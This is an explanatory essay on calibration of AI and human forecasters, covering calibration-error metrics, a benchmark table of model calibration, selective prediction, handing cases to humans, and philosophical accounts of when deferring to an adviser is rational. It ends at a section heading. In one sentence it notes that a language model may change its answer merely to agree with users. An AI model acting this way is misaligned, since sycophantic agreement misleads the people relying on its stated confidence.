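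*Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (2020) found that binned ECE could be too high or too low in finite samples, and that adding bins didn't always help. Futami and Fujisawa (2024), in *Information-theoretic Generalization Analysis for Expected Calibration Error*, derived the number of bins that minimises their bound on the bias. But according to *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026), no method is guaranteed to converge on the true calibration error without some assumption about the forecasts and outcomes.

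When Dimitriadis and colleagues plotted the statistically corrected forecasts for Niamey with 9, 10 and 11 bins, they got three drastically different diagrams. They recommend isotonic regression instead, which determines the bins from the data and assumes that the frequency of truth never falls as the stated probability rises. The method sorts the claims by stated probability and merges neighbouring groups whenever the later group has a lower frequency than the earlier one. If claims at 60%, 70%, 80% and 90% turn out false, true, false and true, it merges the middle two and estimates 0%, 50%, 50% and 100%. For the European ensemble, it put all forecasts from 17% to 38% in one group, where it rained 12.5% of the time.

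The researchers also draw bands around the diagonal by simulating outcomes as if the forecasts were perfectly calibrated and recording how far the curve strays by chance. A curve outside the bands is evidence of miscalibration, provided the claims are independent or at least interchangeable. A hundred claims that all depend on the same election wouldn't meet that condition.

Isotonic regression works poorly for D because D's claims come true less often as its stated probability rises. The method merges all the forecasts into one group at 50%, which gives a resolution of zero instead of 0.16 and a calibration error of 0.48 instead of 0.64. The survey *Classifier Calibration* (2021) warns that isotonic correction is suboptimal for such forecasters. Isotonic estimates can also overfit. *Classifier Calibration with ROC-Regularized Isotonic Regression* (2023) proves that the corrected forecasts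 always have zero calibration error on the data used to fit them.

Other methods keep the idea of ECE but choose the bins differently or do without them. *Human-Alignment, Calibration, and Activation Patterns in Large Language Model Uncertainty* (2026) uses a procedure that adds bins as long as accuracy keeps rising from each bin to the next. *V-ECE* (2026) trains a classifier to predict outcomes from the stated probabilities. To get the average distance right, the classifier only has to identify whether each stated probability is too high or too low, which is easier than estimating the true frequency.

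### How well calibrated current models are

*Confidence Bench* reports ECE and accuracy alongside the Brier scores given earlier, for models from 2025 and early 2026. ffrench-Constant and colleagues used ten equal-width bins. The last column below, calculated from their figures, is accuracy × (1 − accuracy) minus the Brier score, which equals resolution minus calibration error. It measures how much better the model's stated confidence scored than if it had stated its overall accuracy every time.

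| Model | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score | Gain over a constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.069 | 0.103 | 0.079 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.086 | 0.103 | 0.040 |
| Human volunteer | 70.5% | 0.053 | 0.105 | 0.103 |
| GPT-5 Standard | 76.6% | 0.067 | 0.117 | 0.062 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.5% | 0.141 | 0.149 | 0.041 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 67.3% | 0.124 | 0.191 | 0.029 |
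| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.4% | 0.198 | 0.213 | −0.001 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 57.8% | 0.169 | 0.251 | −0.007 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.344 | 0.367 | −0.120 |

Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro have the same Brier score for different reasons. Gemini answered more questions correctly, while Claude's confidence was a better guide to which of its answers were right. The volunteer's confidence was the most informative of all, despite lower accuracy than either model. (The last column is approximate for GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, because they refused some questions and the benchmark scored each refusal as a random guess at 25%.)

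Comparing stated confidence with a constant also changes the assessment of the weaker models. Claude Opus 4.1 was one of the five models with a worse Brier score than random guessing, but its stated confidence scored better than a constant 67% would have. Gemini 2.5 Pro's confidence scored about the same as stating 69% every time, and Flash-Lite would have done far better by always stating 55%.

The low ECEs at the top are hard to tell apart. With 200 questions and ten bins, even a perfectly calibrated model would probably have an ECE of around 0.05 to 0.07, depending on how its stated probabilities were spread. Running the same questions three times doesn't remove this bias. So the benchmark can't show that GPT-5 Standard is better calibrated than Claude Opus 4.6, or that either is noticeably miscalibrated overall. A smoothed ECE without bins separates Claude Opus 4.6 from Gemini 3.1 Pro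 more clearly, at 0.059 against 0.115. ECEs of about 0.2 or more are much too large to be noise.

ECE and the Brier score can also rank models differently. Claude Opus 4.5 had a slightly worse ECE than Opus 4.1 but a clearly better Brier score, largely because it was more accurate. Within the GPT-5 family, the lowest reasoning setting had the worst Brier score (0.141), compared with 0.117 for the standard setting and 0.121 for the highest. The last two differ by no more than run-to-run variation. Newer models weren't reliably better, since Flash-Lite was among the most recent Google models in the test.

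Claude Opus 4.6 was underconfident in all four categories of question. On the supposedly unknowable questions, the stronger models tended to give 25% as their confidence but were right far more often than that. The wrong options may have contained clues to the right answer, in which case 25% was too cautious. The volunteer got 28% of these questions right.

Calibration can also vary with the language of the question. *Beyond the Final Layer* (2025) tested the open models LLaMA-3 and Aya on multilingual exam questions and found that both were much worse calibrated in other languages than in English. Outside English, LLaMA-3's ECE was about 0.23 and Aya's was 0.27 to 0.28, with either 10 or 25 bins. Bin choice matters less when miscalibration is this large.

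In one of that paper's comparisons, LLaMA-3 had its worst ECE in Chinese, 0.42, but nearly its best Brier score outside English, 0.196. In Murphy's decomposition, an average gap of 42 points contributes at least 0.42², or about 0.18, to the Brier score, which leaves almost nothing for the other two terms. Most likely, nearly all the Chinese answers counted as wrong, so there was little uncertainty about whether any given answer was right. The paper advises against interpreting calibration figures where accuracy is no better than chance.

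## Selective prediction: answering only when confident

Many systems use selective prediction, in which a model answers only when its confidence passes a threshold and the other questions go to a person. How well this works depends on whether the model is less confident in its wrong answers than in its right ones.

### The risk-coverage curve

Coverage is the share of questions the model answers at a given confidence threshold, and selective risk is the share of those answers that are wrong. Raising the threshold lowers coverage and usually lowers selective risk. The risk-coverage curve plots selective risk against coverage for every threshold. *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve* (2024) traces the curve to work by El-Yaniv and Wiener in 2010.

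Suppose a model gives ten answers, sorted from most to least confident, and the fourth and ninth are wrong. If it gives only its three most confident answers, the selective risk is zero. With four answers the risk is 25%, with eight it is 12.5%, and with all ten it is 20%. The usual summary is the area under the curve, or AURC, which averages these risks:

$$\text{AURC} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} R_i$$

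Here R_i is the share of errors among the i most confident answers. The ten answers give an AURC of 0.131, and lower is better.

An error at rank k raises every R_i from that rank onwards, so it adds (1/k + 1/(k+1) + … + 1/N)/N to the area. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) gives an equivalent formula. With 1,000 answers, an error at rank 1 adds about 11 times as much as one at rank 500.

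Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, argue that the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC) gives confident errors far too much weight. They compared two systems on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. One system was more accurate and better at separating its right answers from its wrong ones, but had the worse AURC. A handful of very confident errors, out of 446 in total, caused this result, and they occurred on photographs that were ambiguous or mislabelled.

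Their replacement, AUGRC (the area under the generalized risk-coverage curve), divides the number of errors among the accepted answers by all N questions instead of only the answered ones. An error at the top then counts about twice as much as one in the middle. If a is the overall accuracy and AUROC is the chance that a random right answer has higher confidence than a random wrong one, then

$$\text{AUGRC} = (1-\text{AUROC})\,a(1-a) + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-a)^2$$

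This is half the chance that, of two answers picked at random, the more confident one is wrong. (Traub and colleagues' own description leaves out the half.)

When researchers ranked 13 confidence measures on six image datasets by AUGRC instead of AURC, the top three changed on five of the datasets. A smaller comparison in *Leveraging Data to Say No* (2026) reached the same conclusions with either metric. Researchers have also begun to use AUGRC for language models, for example in *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026). AURC's heavy weighting of confident errors is still useful to someone who will consult a model only when it is nearly certain, because those are the errors that person should care about most. However, the weighting also means that a few answers, possibly mislabelled ones, can determine the result.

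In their usual form, both areas also treat a wrong drug dose like a wrong answer in algebra practice. Lei, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *UtilityBench*, instead give a right answer a value of 1, a wrong one −L and an unnecessary refusal −C. If an answer has probability p of being right, answering is better than refusing when p − (1 − p)L ≥ −C, which gives

$$p \ge \frac{L-C}{1+L}$$

With C = 2, the main setting, the threshold for answering is 70% when an error has a penalty of 9 and 97% when it has a penalty of 99. The evaluation covered 20 models and 15,000 questions. Half of the questions call for a refusal, for instance because they rest on a false premise. GPT-5.6 Sol answered 75% of the answerable questions correctly, compared with 62% for Gemini 3.6 Flash. But Gemini had the higher utility score, 0.82 against 0.73 on a scale from 0 to 1, because it avoided more of the errors with high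 penalties and refused 92% of the questions that called for it, compared with 62% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The penalties are rough estimates by language models, and people checked only a selection.

### A badly calibrated model can have a perfect curve

The curve uses confidence only to rank answers. Suppose a model is right on 800 of 1,000 yes-or-no claims and states 52% confidence in every right answer and 51% in every wrong one. Its calibration is terrible, because its 52% answers are always right and its 51% answers are always wrong. Yet no model with the same accuracy could have a better curve. Its selective risk is zero up to 80% coverage, then rises to 20% at full coverage. This matches the upper bound on accuracy that Rabanser and Papernot (2025) use as their benchmark in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*

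A perfectly calibrated forecaster can also have a useless curve. Forecaster B in the previous section gave only forecasts of 90% or 10%. Its resolution was 0.16, but it was always 90% confident in the answer it favoured. Its curve is therefore flat at 10%, because no confidence threshold can separate its right answers from its wrong ones.

Recalibration therefore does little for the curve. If a correction keeps answers in the same order of confidence, the model answers the same questions at each level of coverage. Rabanser and Papernot note that corrections that sort answers into bins create ties, which destroys some of the order. They also note that temperature scaling, which divides the model's raw scores by a constant, can reorder answers slightly when there are more than two options. In their tests on CIFAR-100, which has 100 categories of photograph, temperature scaling improved calibration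 but barely changed the curve. Averaging five separately trained networks improved the curve most.

### Arguing from the curve to deference

Comparing a model's risk-coverage curve with experts' error rate gives only a weak reason to defer to the model above the confidence level where it makes fewer errors. The experts' error rate usually covers all the claims, while the model's covers only those it is confident about, and the experts may find those easier too.

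Suppose the model and the experts judge 1,000 yes-or-no claims. They agree on 900, where the model is 95% confident, and disagree on the other 100, where it is 70% confident. The model is calibrated on both groups, so it makes 45 errors on the first and 30 on the second. The experts make the same 45 errors on the first group and 70 on the second, for an overall error rate of 11.5%.

At 90% coverage, the model's selective risk is 5%, well below 11.5%. At that coverage, the model answers only the 900 claims on which the experts agree with it, so the experts' error rate on those claims is also 5%, and deferring to the model changes nothing. This part of the curve includes no contradicted claims, so it doesn't show how well the model does on them.

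If the model were right on only 30 of the 100 disputed claims instead of 70, the curve would be the same up to 90% coverage but would end at 11.5% instead of 7.5%. AURC would rise only from 0.051 to 0.053, and AUGRC from 0.026 to 0.028. Neither metric therefore differs much between a model that is usually right when it disagrees with experts and one that is usually wrong.

Comparing the model and the experts on the same accepted claims would fix the argument's premise. When they give opposite answers to a yes-or-no claim, exactly one is right, so the model makes fewer errors on the accepted claims only if it is right in more than half of their disagreements. If they never disagree on the accepted claims, their error rates are equal.

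A separate curve for the disagreement set is clearer. The analyst keeps only the claims in that set, ranks them by the model's confidence and plots the model's error rate at each level of coverage. If disagreement means that the model and the experts are on opposite sides of 50%, the experts' error rate is one minus the model's, so the model does better wherever its curve is below 50%. The plot also needs to show how many claims each point is based on. With 100 disputed claims, an error rate near 50% has a standard error of about 5 percentage points at full coverage and 11 at 20% coverage.

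### When higher confidence makes a group's results worse

Earlier research has drawn separate curves for groups of people and images. In *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) studied five datasets where models tend to rely on misleading shortcuts. For example, a model can learn to detect fluid around the lungs by looking for the chest tubes that doctors use to treat it, and then miss it in untreated patients. Abstaining on the least confident answers improved average accuracy on all five datasets. But on CelebA, where models identified hair colour in photographs of celebrities, accuracy in the worst group fell as the confidence threshold rose. On MultiNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, halving coverage raised accuracy from 65% to 75% in the worst group and from 77% to 95% in the next worst.

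Jones and colleagues give each answer a margin, which is half the log-odds of the model's confidence, made negative if the answer is wrong. Suppose a group's margins follow a normal distribution with mean −0.5 and standard deviation 1. The model is then right on 31% of the group when it answers everything. If it answers only when its confidence is above 88%, meaning a margin above 1 or below −1, it is right on only 18% of the answers it gives. So if a model is usually wrong when it contradicts experts, requiring higher confidence could lower its accuracy in those disputes.

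Jones and colleagues found that abstention helped every group when the models were trained to be about equally accurate across groups. *Interpretable and Fair Mechanisms for Abstaining Classifiers* (2025) changes the abstention rule instead. When an income predictor abstained only on uncertain cases, its false-negative rates differed by up to 0.4 between demographic groups. When it also rejected predictions that seemed likely to be unfair, the gap fell to 0.2.

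A confidence threshold can also exclude a group's correct answers. In *One Confidence Threshold, Unequal Coverage*, Yao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested how well commercial interfaces from OpenAI, Microsoft and Perplexity identified what users wanted, using 1,000 requests in each of 51 languages. At a threshold of 90%, OpenAI's gpt-6-luna handled 59% of the English requests, 36% of the Swahili ones and 27% of the Javanese ones. Even when an interface was right in both English and another language, the English version passed the threshold more often, by 9 to 12 percentage points on average. In every language, at most 8.2% of the accepted answers were wrong. For gpt-6-luna, expected calibration error didn't reveal the unequal coverage.

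According to *The Margin Knows the Background* (Sahoo, Puhan and Mahanta, 2026), groups have equal coverage at every threshold only if confidence is statistically independent of group. For this to hold between agreed and disputed claims, the model would have to be as confident when it contradicts experts as when it agrees with them. But a model that treats expert opinion as evidence should be less confident when it contradicts them. Disputed claims will therefore tend to fall below the threshold, even for a good model, and the accepted answers will contain few of them.

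Statistical guarantees on the error rate have the same weakness. A threshold chosen using claims with known answers will very probably keep the error rate on similar future claims below a set limit, say 10%, but only on average across all of them. Salem, Pontes and colleagues found in *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) that the error rate exceeded the limit in up to 47% of trials after a moderate change in the mix of groups. Using a separate threshold for each group eliminated the violations for two of three small models on one benchmark, but lowered coverage by 22 to 37 percentage points. Separate thresholds also require enough claims in each group. For example, showing with 95% confidence that a model errs on fewer than 10% of disputed claims requires testing it on at least 29 of them, with no errors.

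### Handing over to a human

Passing a question to a person helps only if that person is more likely to get it right. The research on learning to defer, where a system learns which cases to hand over, starts from this comparison. Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration*, give the optimal rule when every error costs the same. The system should hand over a case x when

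$$\Pr(\text{human is right}\mid x) > \max_y \Pr(y\mid x)$$

The right-hand side is the probability of the most likely answer given the information available to the system. A model with a well-founded confidence of 60% should still answer if the human would be right only 55% of the time, but at 95% it should hand over to the human if the human would be right 98% of the time. A fixed threshold on the model's confidence doesn't account for how likely the human is to be right.

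Nobody knows the human's chance of being right on each case, so a component called the rejector estimates it. Suppose a model is right on 92% of every kind of scan, while a radiologist is right on 90% overall, but on 99% of one half of the scans and 81% of the other. A rejector that estimates 90% for every scan is calibrated on average, but it never hands a scan to the radiologist, so the team is right 92% of the time. A rejector that distinguishes the two halves hands the first half to the radiologist, which raises the team's accuracy to 95.5%.

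Nalisnick and colleagues prove more generally that the rejector achieves the lowest possible error if and only if the groups within which it is calibrated are fine enough to separate the cases where the human is better from those where the model is. The more specialised the human's knowledge, the finer these groups have to be. Eventually the rejector may need so much of the human's knowledge that the human is no longer necessary.

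The team can't achieve the best result when the human relies on information the system doesn't have. Suppose the two halves of the scans look identical, and the radiologist does better on the first half because of something those patients said. A rejector that uses only the scan can't distinguish the halves, so the team stays at 92%. The team avoids this loss only if the hidden information never changes whether the radiologist or the model is more likely to be right. Handing over cases can still be useful, because the best available rejector does at least as well as always relying on whichever of them is better overall. But experts may contradict a model because they have information it lacks, and the rejector may then have no basis for handing over the case.

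Combining the two answers avoids this problem because the human's answer reflects some of the hidden information. Nalisnick and colleagues examine one method that multiplies the model's odds by the strength of the evidence from the human's answer. The result is correct if the human and the model made their errors independently, but too confident if they relied on the same evidence, like the five experts in the first section who had all read the same paper.

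The researchers tested this by adjusting the model's calibration on photographs that 145 people had classified. The best-calibrated version never gave the best combination. But on images of skin lesions, better calibration helped when the simulated human saw only the patient's age, sex and lesion location.

### No safe rule for combining calibrated advisers

Even if both the model and the experts are calibrated, their probabilities alone don't show whom to follow when they disagree. Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024), in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, consider fixed rules that turn the probabilities of two or more calibrated advisers into a yes or no. They call a rule reliable if it does at least as well as the least accurate adviser on every set of claims. They prove that a reliable rule must always follow the same adviser, except perhaps when another is completely certain.

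An invented record of 100 claims shows how a sensible rule can fail.

| Model says | Experts say | Claims | True |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80% | 40 | 40 |
| 80% | 40% | 10 | 0 |
| 40% | 80% | 10 | 0 |
| 40% | 40% | 40 | 20 |

Suppose two AI systems judge the same 100 claims, and both are perfectly calibrated. Each assigns 80% to 50 claims, of which 40 are true, and 40% to the other 50, of which 20 are true. Each is on the right side of 50% for 70 claims. They disagree on 20 claims, where one assigns 80% and the other 40%, and all 20 are false. Following the more confident system means answering yes to all of these, as does averaging the two probabilities, which gives 60%. Either rule therefore gets 60 of the 100 claims right. Someone who knew that the disputed claims were always false would answer no to them and get 80 right.

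Certainty is an exception because a calibrated adviser who says 100% is always right, whatever anyone else thinks. Peng and colleagues stress that 95% isn't enough, because a 95% forecast may be far from calibrated once the other adviser's probability is known. They suggest that one party could make the decisions and the other override only obvious mistakes. In practice, this arrangement treats near-certainty as certainty, which the theorem doesn't justify.

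The theorem concerns the worst case, so it doesn't show that averaging usually does badly. Peng and colleagues explain that combining predictions often works elsewhere because either the advisers' errors are reasonably independent or someone has learned from past cases how their predictions jointly relate to outcomes. It is hard to assume that a model trained on experts' writing makes errors independent of theirs. Learning from past cases requires a record of both advisers' predictions on the same claims, which separate track records don't provide. In the table, each party's own record would look the same if all 20 disputed claims had been true, along with 30 of the claims both put at 80% and 10 of those both put at 40%.

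## What a record must show before deference is rational

When two calibrated advisers disagree, their separate track records don't determine which one to follow, so a reader who defers to one needs a further reason. Philosophers looking for that reason mostly start by asking what the reader has to believe about an adviser before it makes sense to adopt the adviser's probability.

### Experts and gurus

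The philosopher Elga (2006), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, begins with complete deference. Write P for the reader's probabilities and A for the adviser's. The reader treats the adviser as an expert if, for every claim H in the adviser's field,

$$P(H \mid \text{the adviser's probabilities are } A) = A(H)$$

A reader treats a weather forecaster as an "expert", in the technical sense used here, if the reader adopts her probabilities as their own. If she gives rain a 60% chance, the reader does too. She can be an expert in this sense whatever her qualifications. Deferring to her in this way requires trust in both her information and her judgment, meaning how she turns information into probabilities.

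Elga also considers a case where only her information falls short. He has been secretly seeding the clouds, and the forecaster, who doesn't know this, gives rain 5%. He shouldn't adopt the 5%, but he can still trust her judgment by asking what she would think if she knew. He then treats her as a guru:

$$P(H \mid \text{the adviser's probabilities are } A) = A(H \mid X)$$

where X is the reader's extra information.

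In the drug example, where the model's forecast is 80% and the cardiologists' is 25%, the extra information may be the cardiologists' forecast. Suppose cardiologists forecast 25% three times as often for drugs that fail as for drugs that succeed. If the model's forecast doesn't already reflect theirs, its odds of 4 to 1 should fall to 4 to 3, or 57%. Someone who treated the model as an expert would stay at 80%.

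A reader can try this with a language model by putting the experts' forecast in the prompt and asking again. But the model might change its answer only because it tends to agree with users. It might also count the same evidence twice if its training text included the papers behind the forecast.

Elga thinks hardly anyone deserves to be treated as an expert or a guru. If his forecaster were confident that it would rain eggplants tomorrow, he would conclude that she was crazy. Even a perfect adviser wouldn't deserve absolute trust, because nobody can be certain they have found one.

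### When an adviser disagrees

On partial deference, Elga starts with two friends who consider each other equally good judges of horse races. They watch a race, and each becomes confident that a different horse won. Suppose one of them could reasonably be 70% confident that she was right and her friend was wrong. After many such disputes, she could conclude that she had been right in about 70% of them and was therefore the better judge. She would have reached this conclusion without checking any results, which Elga thinks is absurd. He concludes that she should give the two judgments equal weight.

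The same mistake is easy to make with an AI model. If a model contradicts doctors on 100 unresolved claims, with 70% confidence each time, someone who trusts that confidence will assume the model is right about roughly 70 of them before anyone has checked an outcome.

Equal weight is a special case of Elga's more general rule. When someone learns that an adviser disagrees with her, her confidence that she is right should equal her prior probability of being right in a disagreement under those circumstances. "Prior" means setting aside her reasoning about the disputed issue and the adviser's opinion of it. If she thought beforehand that her friend would be the mistaken one in 80% of their disagreements in hot weather, and they disagree in hot weather, she should be 80% confident that her friend is mistaken.

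The circumstances can include how absurd an answer seems. Suppose two people split a modest restaurant bill, and one calculates that each owes $28 while the other calculates $280. The first can reasonably favour her own answer, because she would have expected beforehand that an answer she found absurd would usually be wrong. If her friend finds $28 equally absurd, she should consider who has usually turned out to be right in such standoffs. But the circumstances can't include the detailed reasoning that led to her answer, because then she would be judging the disputed issue again.

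Elga also states the rule for probabilities, and it extends to a reader with two advisers, who should ask how often the model is right when experts reject its answer. The model's stated confidence, the field and the age of the experts' survey may also matter. For a disputed claim in the invented record from the first section, the rule gives a probability of 40% rather than the model's 80%.

Elga doesn't try to explain how to judge an adviser's competence, which he considers a huge question that differs from field to field. A track record is one way to judge competence.

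### A disputed belief can't vouch for itself

Christensen's *Disagreement, Question-Begging and Epistemic Self-Criticism* defends a principle called Independence. When deciding how far to trust someone else's belief about a claim, people shouldn't rely on the reasoning behind their own belief about it. Otherwise anyone could dismiss a person who disagrees with them by arguing, "I'm right, so she must be wrong this time," and a layperson could dismiss an entire field the same way.

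An AI company therefore can't answer the cardiologists by citing the model's analysis that the drug will pass its trial, and the cardiologists can't dismiss the model just because they have concluded that the drug will fail. Both sides can appeal to results on other claims, or to a fault that anyone could recognise without taking a side, such as the wrong trial report in the model's input. A reader can also check the model's argument herself, but to that extent she is judging the evidence instead of deferring.

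Thomas Kelly, another philosopher, objects that this throws evidence away. Suppose the evidence supports a probability of 20%. One person correctly arrives at 20%, and an equally able colleague mistakenly arrives at 80%. If they both move to 50%, it no longer seems to matter what the evidence supported. Christensen replies that moving to 50% is the right response only to the disagreement, and that the person who started at 80% has still misread the rest of the evidence. He adds that an equally able third person should end up below 50%, since she would arrive at 20% herself and then learn that one of the others agrees with her. Most people can't assess a cardiology trial themselves, so this helps only the readers who can.

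Weatherson (2013), in *Disagreements, Philosophical and Otherwise*, argues that the equal-weight view undermines itself, because able philosophers reject it. Someone who applied the view to that dispute would be only 50% confident in it. If it recommends 50% confidence in some claim and a rival view recommends 70%, giving the two views equal weight leads to 60%, not the 50% that the equal-weight view recommends. Weatherson later decided that this problem affects one motivation for the view rather than the view itself. The problem is less pressing for someone who knows how past disputes turned out, because she doesn't need a default such as equal weight.

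### Advisers who doubt themselves

Philosophers call principles like Elga's expert formula Reflection principles. *Deference Done Better* (Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues, 2021) explains why these principles fail for modest advisers, who aren't certain that their own probabilities are the ones to defer to.

In one example, the adviser is the body of evidence itself, and its opinion is whatever probability the evidence supports. The evidence supports 70% for a claim if the claim is true and 40% if it is false. Someone who learns that the evidence supports 70% should therefore become certain that the claim is true. But Reflection, the principle that she should adopt the adviser's probability once she learns it, requires her to be only 70% confident. A language model could be modest in a similar way, meaning uncertain of its own opinion, if it can't predict what probability it will state.

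The most popular repair, New Reflection, is to adopt the probability the adviser would have after learning its own probabilities. This works like the guru formula, with the adviser's own opinions as the extra information. Dorst and colleagues show that New Reflection is too weak. Suppose there are two possibilities, and the adviser always gives 20% to the true one and 80% to the false one. The adviser could work out the truth if it learned its own probabilities, so a reader who thinks the two possibilities equally likely satisfies New Reflection. But if she lets the adviser place a $1 bet for her at even odds, she will lose every time, while choosing for herself would break even on average.

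"Deference Done Better" proposes that deferring to an adviser means preferring to make any decision using the adviser's probabilities rather than one's own, a condition it calls Value. An adviser can meet this condition even if it is modest, meaning that it is unsure whether it deserves deference. Suppose exactly one of two possibilities is true, and the adviser gives 90% to the first when the first is true and 80% to the second when the second is true. A reader who gives each possibility 50% would prefer to let the adviser decide.

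They prove that Value is equivalent to a condition on estimates, Total Trust. For every quantity X and every number t,

$$E\big[X \mid E_A(X) \ge t\big] \ge t$$

where E is the reader's estimate and E_A the adviser's. If the reader learns only that the adviser's estimate is at least t, her own estimate should also be at least t. The condition also implies its mirror image for estimates of at most t. For a single yes-or-no claim it becomes

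$$P(H \mid A(H) \ge t) \ge t \quad\text{and}\quad P(H \mid A(H) \le t) \le t$$

which they call Simple Trust.

Simple Trust about every claim doesn't guarantee Total Trust. In one counterexample, a bet pays 29, −3 or −13, depending on which of three situations is actual. The reader gives these situations probabilities of 17%, 56% and 27%, so she expects to lose 0.26. The adviser has three possible sets of probabilities, and it would expect a gain and take the bet with any of them. The reader still satisfies Simple Trust for every claim about which situation is actual. A good record on yes-or-no claims alone therefore doesn't justify handing over a decision that depends on how several claims turn out together, such as setting a hospital budget that depends on a drug's approval, price and side effects.

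### The link with expected accuracy

Levinstein proved in 2019, as Dorst and colleagues report, that the reader satisfies Simple Trust for a single claim if and only if she expects the adviser to score at least as well as she does on every continuous, strictly proper score that also rewards being closer to the truth. She expects a tie only if she is certain that their probabilities are the same. Dorst and colleagues extend this to estimates of any quantity, showing that she satisfies Total Trust if and only if she expects the adviser's estimates to be at least as accurate as her own under every strictly proper way of scoring them.

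Decision thresholds help explain the result for a single claim. Suppose the reader's own probability is below a threshold t, so she wouldn't act. Letting the adviser decide changes what she does only when the adviser's probability is at least t. In those cases, acting is at least as good as holding back if and only if the claim is at least t likely to be true given that the adviser's probability is at least t. If she would have acted, the same reasoning applies to the cases where the adviser would hold back. Simple Trust therefore means she expects the adviser to do at least as well as she would at every threshold, and every proper score is a weighted average of the losses at those thresholds.

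A better expected Brier score is not enough to make deference rational for every decision, as an example from the paper shows. The reader gives a claim a 40% probability. She thinks the adviser is equally likely to say 90% or 40%. She also thinks the claim is true 80% of the time when the adviser says 90%, and always false when it says 40%. She therefore expects the adviser's Brier score to be 0.165 and her own to be 0.24. But suppose acting makes sense only above 85%, because acting on a false claim brings a loss of 0.85 and failing to act on a true one brings a loss of 0.15. On her own, she would not act, and her expected loss would be 0.4 × 0.15 = 0.06. The adviser would act whenever it said 90%, for an expected loss of 0.1 × 0.85 = 0.085. She should let it make some decisions about the claim but not this one.

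These comparisons are all against the reader's current probability, so someone who already has the cardiologists' forecast learns very little from a record showing that a model beats the base rate.

### An overconfident adviser who should still decide

People usually defer to an adviser on some questions and not others. They trust a weather forecaster about tomorrow's rain but not about whether to throw out last week's bananas. Dorst and colleagues found that, with this kind of local trust, an adviser can deserve to make the decision even if its probabilities are wrong in a predictable way. In their example, there are four equally likely cases:

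| Case | Claim | Adviser's probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | true | 100% |
| 2 | true | 60% |
| 3 | false | 60% |
| 4 | false | 0% |

The reader starts at 50%. When the adviser says 60%, the claim is true only half the time, so adopting that figure would be a mistake. Simple Trust still holds, because the claim is true in two of the three cases where the adviser says 60% or more, and in one of the three where it says 60% or less.

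Suppose that acting makes sense only when the probability that the claim is true exceeds 55%. On her own, the reader would never act and would miss the two cases out of four in which the claim is true, for an expected loss of 0.5 × 0.45 = 0.225. If she followed the adviser, she would act in the first three cases and be wrong in one, for an expected loss of 0.25 × 0.55 = 0.1375. The adviser also does better at every other threshold, so she should let it decide.

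If she can see the adviser's number first, she can do even better by treating 60% as 50%. She would then act only in the first case, reducing her expected loss to 0.1125. A clinic that must decide in advance whether software or a fixed rule will sort its scans may therefore be right to choose overconfident software. But a doctor who sees the software's probabilities and knows its record should correct them.

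In this example, it is right to hand the adviser every decision that depends only on whether the claim is true. Dorst and colleagues conjecture, but haven't proved, that trusting an adviser about a question always justifies handing over the decisions that depend on it.

### The track-record argument

With these conditions in mind, the argument from a model's good record to deference can be set out as follows:

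1. The model's past probabilities matched how often its claims came true.
2. This claim is like the past ones.
3. The experts' record is worse.
4. Therefore, one should adopt the model's probability for this claim.

Even when past probabilities matched the frequencies, the reason for the match matters. In *Being Rational and Being Wrong*, Dorst asks when calibration is evidence that someone's confidence was justified by their evidence. Suppose a person makes 50 guesses, each with 80% confidence. An observer thinks the average confidence justified by the person's evidence is equally likely to be any whole percentage from 60% to 99%. If 70% of the guesses turn out right, the observer's probability that the person was substantially overconfident (by more than 5 percentage points) should rise from 37.5% to 78%. But if the observer knows the questions were tricky enough to lower the expected share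 of right answers by 10 points, the same result should lower that probability to 22%.

If a model's test questions contained clues that ordinary claims lack, good calibration on the test seems to be weaker evidence that its other claims are well calibrated.

The claims also need to be reasonably independent, unlike a hundred claims that all depend on the same election. Dorst imagines drawing one coin from an urn of 60 two-headed and 40 two-tailed coins, then tossing it ten times. It is reasonable to be 60% confident of heads on each toss, but either all ten tosses will land heads or none will.

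The weakest premise is that this claim is like the past ones. Every claim belongs to many groups, and the share of claims that are true can differ between them. The drug claim belongs to the group of all claims the model has rated 80% likely, and also to the smaller groups of those about medicine, those about heart drugs, and those that specialists thought unlikely. Philosophers call the difficulty of choosing among such groups the reference-class problem. A narrower group contains past claims that are more like this one, but fewer of them, and the narrowest group contains only the claim itself.

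Requiring calibration in every group would be too strict. Dorst points out that even a perfectly rational forecaster is overconfident on the set of guesses it got wrong, since none of those were true. Nobody can identify that set until the answers are known, but a reader can identify the disagreement set beforehand by checking which claims experts reject. If the model is badly calibrated on those claims, the reader can use that fact in deciding whether to defer.

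According to Dorst, deference becomes a problem when the observer has relevant information that the forecaster lacked. If the model gave the drug 80% without access to the cardiologists' forecast of 25%, their dissent is a reason not to adopt its number. Their dissent stops being a reason if the model had their forecast and gave it the right weight, but the model's overall record doesn't show whether it weighted that forecast correctly.

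When there are few past disputes, the reader can combine the model's broad record with its record on disputed claims. Suppose experts have disputed only five of the model's 80% claims, and two of those came true. A reader who treats the broad record as worth ten extra cases, eight of them true, gets (8 + 2)/15, or 67%. Another reader expects dissent to matter and starts with ten cases, five of them true, which gives her 47%. With 50 disputed claims, 20 of them true, they would get 47% and 42%. The estimate depends mostly on each reader's starting assumption until the disputed claims outnumber the ten assumed cases.

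The premise about the experts' record has the same weakness, because a panel can have a worse record overall and still be right more often when it disagrees with the model. Even a fair comparison on the same claims may show only that the experts do worse on one score, which doesn't justify following the model at every decision threshold.

### Adopting the model's number or weighing both

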